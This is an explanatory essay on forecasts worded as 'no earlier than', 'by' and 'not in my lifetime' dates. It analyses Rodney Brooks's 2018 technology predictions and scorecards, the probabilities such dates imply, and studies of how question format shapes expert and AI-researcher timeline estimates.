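# Predictions phrased as "no earlier than", "by" and "not in my lifetime": what they assert and how they can be checked

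## The three date forms and the 2018 list that uses them

A date bracket is a prediction that limits when an event will happen by naming an earliest date, a latest date, or both. Two examples are "Electric cars will not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027" and "a private company will launch people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018". Some forecasters, especially those who doubt that new technology will arrive as fast as its makers promise, use brackets instead of percentages. The best-known collection is by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published 43 rows of them on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel, and has graded them in public every year since. His three labels are NET ("no earlier than"), BY, and NIML ("not in my lifetime").

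### Why a prediction needs a date

In April 2007, when Apple was about to release the iPhone, Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, told USA Today, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share." MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) excerpted the interview. Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) included the remark eighteen months later, and it has appeared on lists of bad technology forecasts ever since.

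Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, and the journalist Dan Gardner use Ballmer's remark in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) to show how hard such predictions are to grade. The remark looks plainly wrong, but Ballmer did not define "significant" or name the market. According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of the book's argument, the iPhone held 42% of the US smartphone market, which makes him look foolish, but only 6% of the worldwide mobile phone market, which makes his prediction look much more reasonable.

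Ballmer's next sentences clarify this a little. He spoke of the 1.3 billion phones that get sold and guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3%, so he seems to have meant all phones worldwide. Six percent is twice the top of that guess, but he never said whether that would be significant or when to check. A new phone starts from zero, so a forecast of a tiny share is bound to look good in the first months, and the verdict can change with the year chosen.

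The missing date is a separate fault from the vague wording. A prophecy that the world will end tomorrow can be checked the day after, but if it gives no date, the prophet can always ask for more time. An undated denial like Ballmer's has the reverse problem, because one good year for Apple refutes it but no number of bad years can confirm it.

Tetlock and Gardner call a forecast without a time frame absurd, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2015). They add that the people who make such forecasts are mostly honest. Speaker and audience share a rough sense of the period they mean, so nobody notices at the time that it was left unstated. Years later, memories have faded and each side remembers a different period. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, was harder on famous pundits, who in his view have learned to sound daring without giving conditions,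 a time frame or a likelihood. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a vaguely phrased forecast about the distant future can also be impossible to judge once its time has come.

Ballmer could have said that Apple would not sell 5% of the world's mobile phones in any calendar year before 2012. The number and the year are invented, but a claim like this specifies a market, a threshold and a date, so anyone with the sales figures could check it. It still gives no probability, which forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments must provide for a defined outcome and period. A date bracket supplies the period and, if its author takes care, the outcome.

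### Brooks and his reasons

Brooks had just turned 63 when he published his list. He had worked in artificial intelligence and machine learning for more than forty years, taught at MIT, and founded robot companies. According to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, one of them has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Another, Robust AI, deploys mobile robots in warehouses and factories. The doubts come from a man who has spent his career getting robots out of the laboratory, and he rejects the label "techno-pessimist" in favor of "techno-realist".

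Brooks (2018) had spent the previous months writing essays against what he saw as hype about AI. He conceded that this was easy, since neither he nor the physicists, entrepreneurs and academics he was arguing with bore any responsibility for being right. He therefore said he would attach dates to his own predictions and leave them on his blog, where anyone could check them later and hold him to the result.

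The disagreement was mostly about how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. Brooks's main example was self-driving cars. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had an autonomous van drive 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. Thirty years later, weeks before Brooks posted his list, Waymo began running the first cars with nobody inside on public roads, in Phoenix. Brooks expected the remaining steps to take much longer than many people thought, because sensors had to get cheaper and pick-ups, regulation and liability had to be worked out. He explained that his car milestones concern profitable businesses that can last, not demonstrations.

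Brooks had a rough rule for choosing dates. If nobody has demonstrated something even in a laboratory, it is a very long way off, even if physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions are already in use at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may come fairly soon, unless people decline to adopt it. Brooks admitted that this rule would have given him the wrong date for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. Engineers had defined it by 1996, and he would have expected it to be universal by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. His other example was SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which the company announced in 2011 for a first flight in 2013 and which had still not flown when he wrote.

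A forecaster with this outlook can use an earliest date to answer somebody else's schedule. SpaceX had talked of landing cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks answered with NET 2026. The company had also talked of sending two paying customers around the Moon in late 2018. Brooks answered with NET 2020 and added that the 2018 date was "not going to happen".

Brooks also tried to avoid the other problem with Ballmer's prediction, an undefined word. He had recently written on Twitter that people got to the Moon the last time without AI or machine learning. Someone objected that the mission used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for tracking a spacecraft from noisy measurements, and that this counts as machine learning. Brooks thought the objection absurd and expected many more like it from people claiming that some event on his list had already happened, so he wrote careful definitions for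 some rows. A flying car must be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and must carry a person in office clothes, without a pilot's license, on a trip of about 100 miles, much of it in the air. Other rows have no such definition. One predicts when venture capitalists will realize that an investment needs more than deep learning (the method behind most recent AI) to pay off, and Brooks noted beside it that there would be no way to know exactly when that changed.

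Brooks's 2018 list runs for 32 years, to 1 January 2050, when he would be 95. Twelve months after the list came out, Brooks (2019) promised to try to grade himself every year for 32 years, "if I last that long", so the last review would fall on the day the list ends.

### What each form means

A NET ("no earlier than") date is the earliest an event can happen if the prediction is correct. For example, Brooks gives "Electric cars hit 30% of US car sales" a date of NET 2027. He is wrong only if that happens before 2027. If electric cars reached 30% in 2027, in 2045 or never, the prediction would still be correct.

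BY gives a latest date. Brooks predicted that a private company would next launch people on a suborbital flight, one that goes up and comes down without circling the Earth, BY 2018. Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018. In everyday English "by 2018" might mean before 2018 begins, which would make the prediction wrong. The 2018 post didn't specify which meaning applied, but the 2019 scorecard did. A BY 2018 prediction is correct if the event happened during 2018, and a NET 2019 prediction is correct if the event did not happen in 2018 or earlier. The cutoff for both is the end of 2018, so for any one event BY 2018 and NET 2019 are exact opposites.

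Where Brooks gives both limits for one event, they form a window. He predicted that suborbital flights with paying customers would run more than once a week, NET 2022 and BY 2026. The window runs from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2026, and the prediction is wrong if flights reach that frequency before it starts or have not reached it by the time it ends.

Brooks tied NIML to the calendar from the start, rather than to his own lifespan. The 2018 post defines it as not until after 1 January 2050, and the 2019 scorecard as not until beyond 31 December 2049. The definitions differ by a day at most, and in practice NIML means NET 2050. One of the NIML rows is regular passenger service between two cities by Hyperloop, a scheme for sending capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour. Brooks allowed that a demonstration of some significance might happen before then, but not a commercially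 viable system.

### How the 43 rows divide

Sorted by form, the original tables come out like this:

| Form | Self-driving cars | Robotics and AI | Space | All | Fails if the event comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET only | 14 | 8 | 6 | 28 | too soon |
| NIML | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | too soon |
| Window | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | too soon or too late |
| BY only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | too late |
| All | 18 | 14 | 11 | 43 | |

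Thirty-four of the 43 rows, or 79%, can fail only if the event comes too soon. This is true of 17 of the 18 rows in the car table. Some rows hold several dates because Brooks split a few inventions into stages. For example, a robot that can find its way around almost any American home has separate dates for a laboratory demonstration (NET 2026), an expensive product (NET 2030) and an affordable product (NET 2035). The rows contain 53 dates in total, including 36 NET, 6 NIML and 10 BY. NET and NIML dates together make up 79% of these, the same share as when counting rows.

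The fifty-third date, for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into recognizable, repeated patterns, has no label. Brooks gave the laboratory demonstration as NET 2023 and then wrote only "Deployed systems: 2025". A system in wide use in 2024 would prove him wrong if he meant NET 2025 and right if he meant BY 2025. He might also have meant the year 2025 itself. He commented beside the row that the agent would go quickly from demonstration to wide use because products like Amazon Echo already existed, which suggests a latest date or a best guess but doesn't settle what he meant. The date was still unlabeled when he reprinted the table in 2026. The row is among the 28 in the table above because of its NET 2023 date.

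Just four rows give only a latest date, and three of those concern opinion: academics complaining about the limits of deep learning (BY 2017), the technical press reporting those limits (BY 2018), and the popular press running stories that the era of deep learning is over (BY 2020). The fourth is the suborbital flight. For the machines themselves, Brooks mostly gave earliest dates, so his predictions are mainly at risk of being wrong if technology arrives faster than he expected.

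One of the four was dated BY 2017, a deadline that expired on 31 December 2017, the day before he published, so it was hardly a prediction. He commented on that row that the grumbling had already begun.

### The grading colors

Brooks introduced his colors in the 2019 scorecard. Green means a prediction was accurate. Red means it was too pessimistic because the event happened before the earliest date he allowed. An NIML prediction, for example, would turn red if the event happened before 2050. Blue means a prediction was too optimistic, as when a BY date passes and the event hasn't happened. A prediction with only an earliest date can therefore turn green or red, one with only a latest date can turn green or blue, and one with both can turn any of the three colors.

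He recognized that an event given as NET 2022 might still not have happened by 2035, and that its row would stay green no matter how long the event took. He reserved a paler blue for such cases but said only that he might start using it.

On the first scorecard, Brooks marked five predictions correct and none wrong. Two of the five deserve less credit than the rest. One was the deadline that had expired before publication. The other was that the trip around the Moon would happen no earlier than 2020. Brooks marked it correct a year early because SpaceX had switched the trip to a different rocket and was now talking about 2023. Grades given before the date has arrived are called early calls here, and he has made many more of them since.

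Brooks wrote in 2019 that green meant he had got things "exactly right". That is too generous for a "no earlier than" (NET) date, because green shows only that the event did not happen before then. His later remarks about Mars are closer to this meaning. He gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo landed there earlier and NET 2036 for a first permanent colony. By 2026 he thought both dates wildly optimistic, but he still expects to tick them off when those years arrive, as "having been not wrong".

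By the middle of 2026 he had colored every date before 2030, including seven that he colored ahead of time in that year's post alone, and he counted 19 predictions still open, five of them NIML. He plans to continue the reviews each 1 January without the long tables. He will also keep using "hemming and hawing", a verdict he added in 2025 for things that arrive in a form nobody had promised.

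## What each form says about probability

None of the 53 dates on Brooks's list comes with a percentage, but each one implies something about probability. Let F(t) be the cumulative probability, meaning the probability that an event happens on or before the date t. F never falls as t moves later, but it doesn't have to reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

Each label limits F at the end of a particular year:

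| Form | Example from the list | What it means for F |
|---|---|---|
| NET | Electric cars hit 30% of US car sales, NET 2027 | Small at the end of 2026 |
| BY | Private company launches people on a suborbital flight, BY 2018 | Large at the end of 2018 |
| Window | Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, NET 2022 and BY 2026 | Small at the end of 2021, large at the end of 2026 |
| NIML | Regular Hyperloop service between two cities | Small at the end of 2049 |

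BY 2018 means that F at the end of 2018, the probability that the event has happened by then, is close to 1. NET 2019 means that the same probability is close to 0. Neither label specifies how close. A forecaster who thought the probability was 50% could not honestly use either.

A window involves two such numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives weekly suborbital flights a 10% chance of starting before 2022 and a 90% chance of starting by the end of 2026. The chance that they start inside the window is the difference, 80%, even though the forecaster is 90% confident in each limit. The 10% chance that they don't start by the end of 2026 includes the chance that they never start.

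### Two forecasters who give the same date

Suppose that at the start of 2018 two forecasters are considering an invention that does not yet exist. Forecaster A gives it a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, and Forecaster B gives it 0.5%. If the yearly chance is h, the probability that the invention has arrived after n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Over the ten years from the start of 2018 to the end of 2027, that probability is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, for A and 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, for B.

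| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 3% | 0.5% |
| Chance before 2028 | 26% | 5% |
| Chance before 2050 | 62% | 15% |
| Median date | 2040 | 2156 |
| Latest NET date with at most a 10% chance of being beaten | 2021 | 2039 |

Both could say "no earlier than 2028", since both think the invention will probably not arrive before then. But A thinks it will more likely than not arrive by 2050, while B might say "not in my lifetime". If the invention has not arrived when 2028 begins, both were right, and someone who started out undecided between their views should now favor B's by only about 56 to 44.

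A and B's disagreement shows once they agree on what "small" means. If the event may have at most a 10% chance of happening before the NET date, the latest date A can give is 2021 and the latest B can give is 2039. With a 5% limit, those dates are 2019 and 2028.

The same problem appears when a listener tries to work out from the date what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster says "NET 2028" in January 2018 and thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year. Their median arrival year is 2042 if they mean a 25% chance of arrival before 2028, 2083 if they mean 10%, and 2707 if they mean 1%.

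### Why an earliest date gives no median

Assuming a steady yearly chance makes a NET date look more informative than it is, because one number then determines the whole curve. Few technologies follow that pattern. Without the assumption, a listener who knew F at the end of 2027 exactly would still not know the median.

Two forecasters who both put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 5% can mean the same thing by "NET 2028" even if they disagree about later years. One might know that a company plans to launch the product in 2028 and give that year a further 60%, which puts the median in 2028. The other might suspect the idea is unworkable and give all the years after 2027 a further 15% in total. That forecaster's F levels off at 20% and never reaches one half, so there is no median date.

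A NET date is compatible with doubt that the event will happen at all, as Brooks's row on flying cars shows. He gave NET 2036 for the year when any US resident with enough money can buy one, and commented beside it, "There is a real possibility that this will not happen at all by 2050." The date implies a low probability that this happens by the end of 2035, and the comment implies a probability noticeably below 100% that it happens by the end of 2049, when the list ends. If "a real possibility" meant 30%, that second probability would be 70% at most. The same comment would have undercut a prediction of BY 2049.

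An earliest date suits someone who can rule out the near future but has no firm view of what happens after that. Brooks thought forecasters were in this position with most new inventions. Researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and the Sun shows that the physics works, but he doubted that many people would believe any date for making it practical. He wrote that it is much harder to be confident that completely new ideas will be ready for use within any particular time.

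### A hard bound, a low quantile or a best guess

Under the 2018 post, a reader who worked on the forecasting site Metaculus asked Brooks how to turn his dates into numbers. Was each one the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance? There are at least three ways to read a NET date:

- **Hard bound.** The event cannot happen before the date, so F is zero until then.
- **Low quantile.** The event could happen before the date but probably won't, so F just before it is perhaps 5% or 10%.
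- **Best guess.** The forecaster expects the event at about that date, so F just before it is not far from 50%.

Brooks treated "no earlier than" (NET) as a hard bound. He explained that most of his dates were NET, and that he was "100% sure" the event would not happen before the named year but was not predicting it for that year. He added that this would make his predictions relatively easy to score.

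Taken literally, that means zero probability of early arrival for almost every one of his 36 NET dates, and some scoring formulas give an unlimited penalty when an event assigned zero probability happens. Brooks sounded less certain in another reply under the same post, where he was "sure I will be wrong about many things". Only ten of his dates were BYs, so those things probably included some NET dates. Two years later Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, worried that one dated prediction, which he declined to name, might prove too pessimistic. On 1 January 2021 he graded his prediction about venture capitalists (NET 2021) too pessimistic because many of them had already seen through the hype, and he blamed the date on his frustration with them. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, still listed it as the only prediction that had proved too pessimistic.

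One failure gives readers a reason not to enter zero as the probability that a date will be beaten. If each of the 42 NET and NIML dates had a 2% chance of being beaten, the expected number of failures over the whole 32 years would be about one (0.84). The failure doesn't prove that Brooks had doubts in 2018, since people are often certain and wrong.

The low-quantile reading fits other remarks Brooks made in 2018. Beside NET 2026 for landing cargo on Mars, he wrote that the date was optimistic, but that someone might push to make it happen as a demonstration. Beside NET 2036 for a permanent Mars colony, he wrote that it would be magical for the human race if it happened by then. Both remarks are also consistent with a hard bound, because they concern the named year and not the years before it. But Brooks would not have called 2026 optimistic if it were his best guess.

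The flying-car comment is weaker evidence than it looks. It easily fits a hard bound or a low quantile, but it also fits a best guess, at least if that means a median. Someone who put the median at the start of 2036 and assumed a steady yearly chance from 2018 would still give about a 29% chance that no flying car would be on sale before 2050, which is a real possibility by most standards.

Brooks's BY dates were less firm than his NET ("no earlier than") dates. For generally available dexterous robot hands he gave "NET 2030 BY 2040 (I hope!)". A person can hope for something they think has a 30% chance, so the note makes BY 2040 a weak claim. He added no such qualification to NET 2030. He also told a reader that he was comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had used too many BYs.

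Brooks later described another BY date in much stronger terms. The 2018 table gave NET 2023 and BY 2027 for the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes his January 2024 scorecard, which gives the prediction as no earlier than 2023 "but certainly by 2027". The word "certainly" was not in the original row, and by the time he used it he had decided that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had become the next big thing in 2023. It is easier to be certain in hindsight, but Brooks has still used BY for both a hope and a certainty.

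The annual reviews are the main evidence for the best-guess reading. In 2021 Brooks called himself "technically correct" about the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021), since none had opened before 2021. A year later he changed the color to "too optimistic" because nobody seemed to be building one. A late lane could not make a NET date wrong, so he was grading an expectation that the lane would open around then.

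He did something similar with electric cars. In January 2023 their sales were growing quickly, and Brooks thought they might reach 30% of the US market in 2026, 2027 or 2028. At worst, he wrote, he had been too pessimistic in predicting "ten years rather than nine". He also said he would know in five years, at the start of 2028, whether the prediction was accurate. But NET 2027 depends only on sales up to the end of 2026, so sales during 2027 matter only if he was predicting that 2027 would be the year.

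By 2026 Brooks often treated NET dates as expected arrival dates in his reviews. In the robotics section of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that "my predicted time of arrival has now come" but the capabilities had not, although nearly all the dates in question were NETs. That summer he said that two more NET dates, NET 2030 and NET 2035 for home-navigating robot products, were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated such a robot even in a laboratory. A lack of progress would count against a forecast that the robot will arrive around 2030, but it makes a NET date more likely to hold, because the product is less likely to arrive too soon. Yet the same post repeats his original definition of NET.

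Brooks's remark that he had been "lucky on that date" about the next big thing could support either reading. He had given the date as NET 2023, and he thinks it arrived in 2023. He may have felt lucky because the year matched exactly, as a correct best guess would. Or he may have felt lucky because ChatGPT had caught the public's attention in December 2022 and a slightly faster rise would have come before his date, which would mean that the chance of an early arrival was never zero.

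The 2018 wording is a better guide to what Brooks asserted than his later remarks, since he wrote it before he knew any outcomes. It supports the reading that he thought an event was very unlikely to happen before its NET date, and a reader who needs a number could reasonably put that chance at a few percent. His later remarks suggest that he also had arrival times in mind, some not long after the NET dates, but he didn't write those down. Other people may interpret such phrases differently, which experiments could test.

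### Order and nested predictions

Another reader thought Brooks had put two robotics predictions in the wrong order. Brooks had given dexterous hands a date of NET 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog a date of NET 2048. The reader pointed out that dog-level intelligence evolved many millions of years before dexterous hands. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both and so "in some sense did not specify an actual order".

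The reply is correct for two "no earlier than" dates. The dog could arrive in 2050 and the hands in 2070, and neither date would be wrong. The reply also counts against reading the dates as best guesses, because best guesses of 2030 for the hands and 2048 for the dog would put the hands first.

But Brooks had overlooked that he also dated the hands BY 2040, eight years before his earliest date for the dog. Those two limits together do imply an order. If he was 90% confident in BY 2040 and 95% confident in NET 2048, the chance that at least one limit fails is at most 15%. The dog can come first only if that happens, so he would have to be at least 85% confident that the hands come first. His reply makes more sense if "(I hope!)" meant that BY 2040 was hardly a prediction.

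When another reader suggested that the order of the inventions mattered more than the dates, Brooks agreed that sequencing was "definitely part of my analysis". So he had an order in mind when he chose the dates, even though "no earlier than" dates don't commit him to it.

Some predicted events cannot happen before others, whatever dates they are given. Brooks gave NET 2025 for driverless taxi services in 10 major US cities and NET 2028 for services in 50 of the 100 biggest. Services cannot reach 50 cities before they reach 10, so the probability that they have reached 50 by any given date can be no higher than the probability that they have reached 10.

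If ten cities are unlikely before 2025, fifty are at least as unlikely before 2025, so the second row adds information only about 2025, 2026 and 2027. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, because a forecaster could think fifty cities very unlikely before 2028 and still be almost certain of ten. A 40% chance of ten cities before 2028, with a 10% chance of fifty by then if ten are reached, would also give fifty cities a 4% chance.

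Brooks's argument for the 50-city date starts from Waymo, which by his count was operating in five US cities at the start of 2026 and had promised five more that year. Even if it kept that promise, it would have to go from ten cities to 50 during 2027 to beat his date, which he thought unlikely. In mid-2026 he used the same argument to mark the prediction correct early.

He also relaxed the definition when he made that early call. In 2018 he had meant cars that need no human help, but he now agreed to count services whose cars can get instructions from a remote operator. Every service that meets the strict definition also meets the relaxed one, so if fifty cities don't have the relaxed kind before 2028, they don't have the strict kind either. Because the relaxed event can't come later than the strict one, the change made Brooks's NET prediction harder to satisfy, whereas it would have made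 a BY prediction easier to satisfy.

The flying-car rows are also nested, or very nearly. Brooks gave NET 2036 for a flying car that anyone can buy, NET 2042 for flying cars making up 0.01% of US cars (about 26,000 vehicles, by his estimate), and NIML for 0.1%. The country could hardly have that many flying cars if ordinary buyers couldn't get one. So if he thought there was a 30% chance of none being on sale by 2050, he should have given each of the other two milestones at least a 30% chance of being missed by then. The comment on the first row therefore partly supports the NIML.

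Predicting an event BY a date also predicts, BY the same date, any easier event that it requires. Brooks predicted that a US rocket would next carry people into orbit BY 2021, and that two different companies would have done it BY 2022. If two companies had done it by the end of 2022, at least one would have done it by then, so the separate prediction for the first company only moved its deadline a year earlier. That prediction came true when SpaceX launched its first crew in 2020, but the prediction about two companies failed because Boeing did not launch a crew until June 2024.

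## How people word and read one-sided dates

One of Brooks's readers wondered whether his dates were meant as 50% dates. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades. None of the experiments described here used Brooks's phrases, and most concerned amounts or probabilities instead of years, so any conclusion drawn from them about "no earlier than" (NET) dates is an inference.

### Phrases with a direction

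Teigen (2025), a Norwegian psychologist, described an early experiment in a lecture. Forecaster A says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October. Forecaster B says it is not quite certain that it will. Two-thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a second group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said A had been more right.

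The forecaster who seemed less confident got more credit when the event happened. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "not quite certain" draws it to the ways the event might not happen. Teigen calls this a phrase's directionality. He and a colleague later tested for it by asking people to complete statements containing a probability phrase.

The wording of a one-sided probability estimate can also affect what people think about. If the chance of some climate event is 60%, both "more than 50%" and "less than 70%" are true. *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports experiments with such estimates in climate forecasts. "More than" statements led people to think about the event occurring, while "less than" statements led them to think about it not occurring. "Less than 70%" can therefore sound more doubtful than "more than 50%", even though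 the number is larger.

The oil-price result could also apply to dates. Suppose a company announces that its product could arrive as early as 2028, and a skeptic replies that it will arrive no earlier than 2028. Neither expects it in 2027 or rules out 2045. If the oil-price result carries over, people will think the company was right if the product arrives in 2028 and the skeptic was right if it arrives in 2045, although both statements fit both outcomes.

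### Whether "no earlier than 2028" suggests 2028

Saying that a product will arrive "no earlier than 2028" suggests delay, but the choice of 2028 may also suggest that it will arrive soon after. Listeners usually expect a speaker to give the most informative limit they can defend, and someone who is sure that the product won't arrive before 2045 could say so. A listener might therefore conclude that the speaker considers 2029 or 2030 realistic, and guess that the product will arrive around then.

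That guess goes beyond what the speaker said. In a review of research on uncertainty phrases, Teigen distinguishes how accurately people understand the probability a speaker has in mind from what else they infer from the wording, whether or not the speaker intended it. The idea that a NET date is close to the expected date is one of these additional inferences.

How strongly a "no earlier than" (NET) date suggests that the speaker expects the event around then probably depends on what the speaker was replying to. When Brooks answered SpaceX's plan to land cargo on Mars by 2022 with NET 2026, he chose a year in the 2020s because of the company's schedule. A reader who knew about the schedule had less reason to think he expected a landing in 2026 than a reader who found the date in a table with nothing beside it.

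There is little direct evidence of how people read Brooks's list beyond that one reader's question and Brooks's own later remarks. The experiments support a guess that readers will take "no earlier than 2028" as skeptical, but they don't show whether a typical reader would put the median at 2030 or 2050.

People may judge a limit differently once they know the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals*, expected people to treat the edge of a forecast range as a border between right and wrong. A temperature forecast widened to 8–17 °C is less informative beforehand, but may make the forecaster look more accurate afterward because the range covers more outcomes.

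A "no earlier than" (NET) date has no upper limit. Before 2027, "NET 2027" can sound like a forecast of roughly 2027, so a forecaster can, without meaning to mislead anyone, get credit for a precise-sounding prediction that was very hard to get wrong.

### Choosing a limit or judging one

A forecaster who writes "NET 2028" chooses the date but does not say how confident they are. Someone else could choose the date and ask the forecaster how likely the event is before then. Jørgensen and Teigen (2002), in *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, compared two methods like these for asking about software projects.

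Twenty-nine experienced developers and project managers at a Norwegian company were paid to take part in an experiment and randomly divided into two groups. Everyone first estimated the most likely number of work-hours for a task. One group then gave a minimum and a maximum that they were about 90% sure would include the actual number. The other group gave the probability that the actual number would fall between half and double their estimate.

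The participants practiced on 10 past projects and then estimated 30 tasks that a telecommunications company had already completed. They learned the actual number of hours after each estimate. The hit rate is the share of ranges that included the actual hours. Jørgensen reports the following results in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, which also covers a later field study.

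| Tasks | Chose own limits: confidence | Chose own limits: hit rate | Judged set limits: average confidence | Judged set limits: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 90% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |

People who chose their own limits were badly overconfident. They improved with feedback but were still overconfident after 40 tasks. Among people who judged preset limits, the average error never exceeded six percentage points.

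The field study covered 70 real projects at two companies. In the 47 projects where estimators chose 90% limits, the actual work fell inside them only 74% of the time. For the other 23 projects, Jørgensen set the limits at half and double the estimate. Estimators gave separate probabilities that the work would take more than the lower limit and less than the upper one. Their average confidence was 88%, and they were right 87% of the time. Easier projects don't explain the better result, because the estimates for these 23 had larger errors on average (36% against 22%).

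Those two questions closely resemble NET and BY. Each concerns one limit, and an estimator can be 99% sure of the lower limit but only 70% sure of the upper. For dexterous robot hands, a percentage for each date would have shown how much less confident Brooks was in his hopeful BY date than in his NET date.

Jørgensen offers two explanations for the difference. One is that past experience is easier to use when somebody else sets the limit. A manager who remembers that one project in ten ran over its estimate by more than half can directly answer a question about an overrun of that size, but needs more calculation to find a 90% limit. An AI forecaster could similarly ask how many past technologies went from prototype to wide use within ten years, though deciding which technologies are comparable is harder than looking up a company's old projects.

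His other explanation is that developers want to look competent. One developer told researchers that giving very wide limits "indicates a total lack of competence" and preferred narrower limits, even if they missed more often. Managers did consider developers with narrower ranges more skilled, even after learning that those developers were strongly overconfident.

Public forecasters face similar pressure. An early year is the cautious choice for a NET date. "No earlier than next year" would rarely be wrong about an invention that doesn't exist yet, but it wouldn't interest many readers. A forecaster who wants to say something interesting has a reason to choose a later year, which is more likely to be wrong. Someone judging a date that another person chose can be cautious by giving a less extreme percentage.

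The advantage of set limits does not extend to every question. The range from half to double an estimate is wide, and when researchers asked about a narrow one, software developers thought there was at least a 60% chance that the actual time would be within 10% of their estimate, but this was true for only 15% of projects. In Jørgensen's field study, asking about a set limit improved the overall level of confidence, but the two methods were about equally weak at distinguishing the more uncertain projects from the less uncertain ones.

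Attaching a standard confidence level to NET dates may not be enough to fix them. When researchers asked separate groups for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% ranges, all four gave ranges of about the same width. In the earlier example of two forecasters, going from a 10% limit to a 5% limit moved Forecaster B's latest NET date by 11 years. A real forecaster who had not done the arithmetic might name the same year for both limits.

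### Asking experts when something will happen

Researchers who survey experts about new technology also have to choose between these formats. An early example is the long-range forecasting study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published in 1964 at the American research institute RAND. They asked panels of experts when future developments would happen and allowed "never" as an answer.

With a "never" option, skeptics don't have to invent a distant year. The option also lets a group's median be calculated when some members expect that the event won't happen, since "never" comes after every year. If four of nine experts say "never", the median is the latest year that the other five gave. If five say it, the median is "never". A NET date needs no such option, but it doesn't show which experts doubt that the event will ever happen.

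Modern surveys of AI researchers collect probabilities as well. The best-known series, run by AI Impacts, concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gets one of two versions. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), respondents with the fixed-probabilities version estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. Those with the fixed-years version estimate how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

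Both versions ask for points on the same curve of cumulative probability. Someone who gives a 50% chance within 20 years in one version should name 20 years for 50% in the other. Researchers don't answer that way, and the difference has appeared repeatedly:

- **2016 survey.** Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, received answers from 352 machine learning researchers. Fixed probabilities led to earlier dates. Their regression implies that the median time to HLMI was about 29% shorter, if its coefficient compares the two groups directly, and the evidence for a difference was modest (p = 0.044).
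- **2019 survey.** Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. In a model that also included demographic characteristics, the version of the question was the only significant predictor of the timelines.
- **2023 survey.** Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,714 answered about HLMI. The 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

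Counting from the 2023 survey, one version of the question puts the 50% date at about 2040 and the other at about 2057. The combined forecast moved 13 years, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, so changing the question moved the date more than a year of rapid AI progress did. The progress still mattered, since even the later 2023 date was closer than the 2022 combined forecast, which was 37 years away.

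Part of the gap could come from how researchers process the answers. Someone in the fixed-years group might give 10% for 10 years, 20% for 20 years and 40% for 50 years. That person has not named a 50% date, so the researchers have to estimate one by fitting a curve and extending it. Someone in the fixed-probabilities group names the year directly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgment calls.

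Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give the two equal weight. In the software studies, Jørgensen could compare stated confidence with what happened. The AI surveys offer no such comparison, so they show that the format changes the answer, but not that people who judge a fixed year are more realistic.

The description of the event can matter even more than the format. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 as the 50% date for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. The questions also differed in other ways. People who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Grace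 and colleagues could not tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth round in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about the method, she still listed its results as coming soon. Some newer panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also fix the year but ask how capable AI will be by then.

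### Applying the findings to a public list

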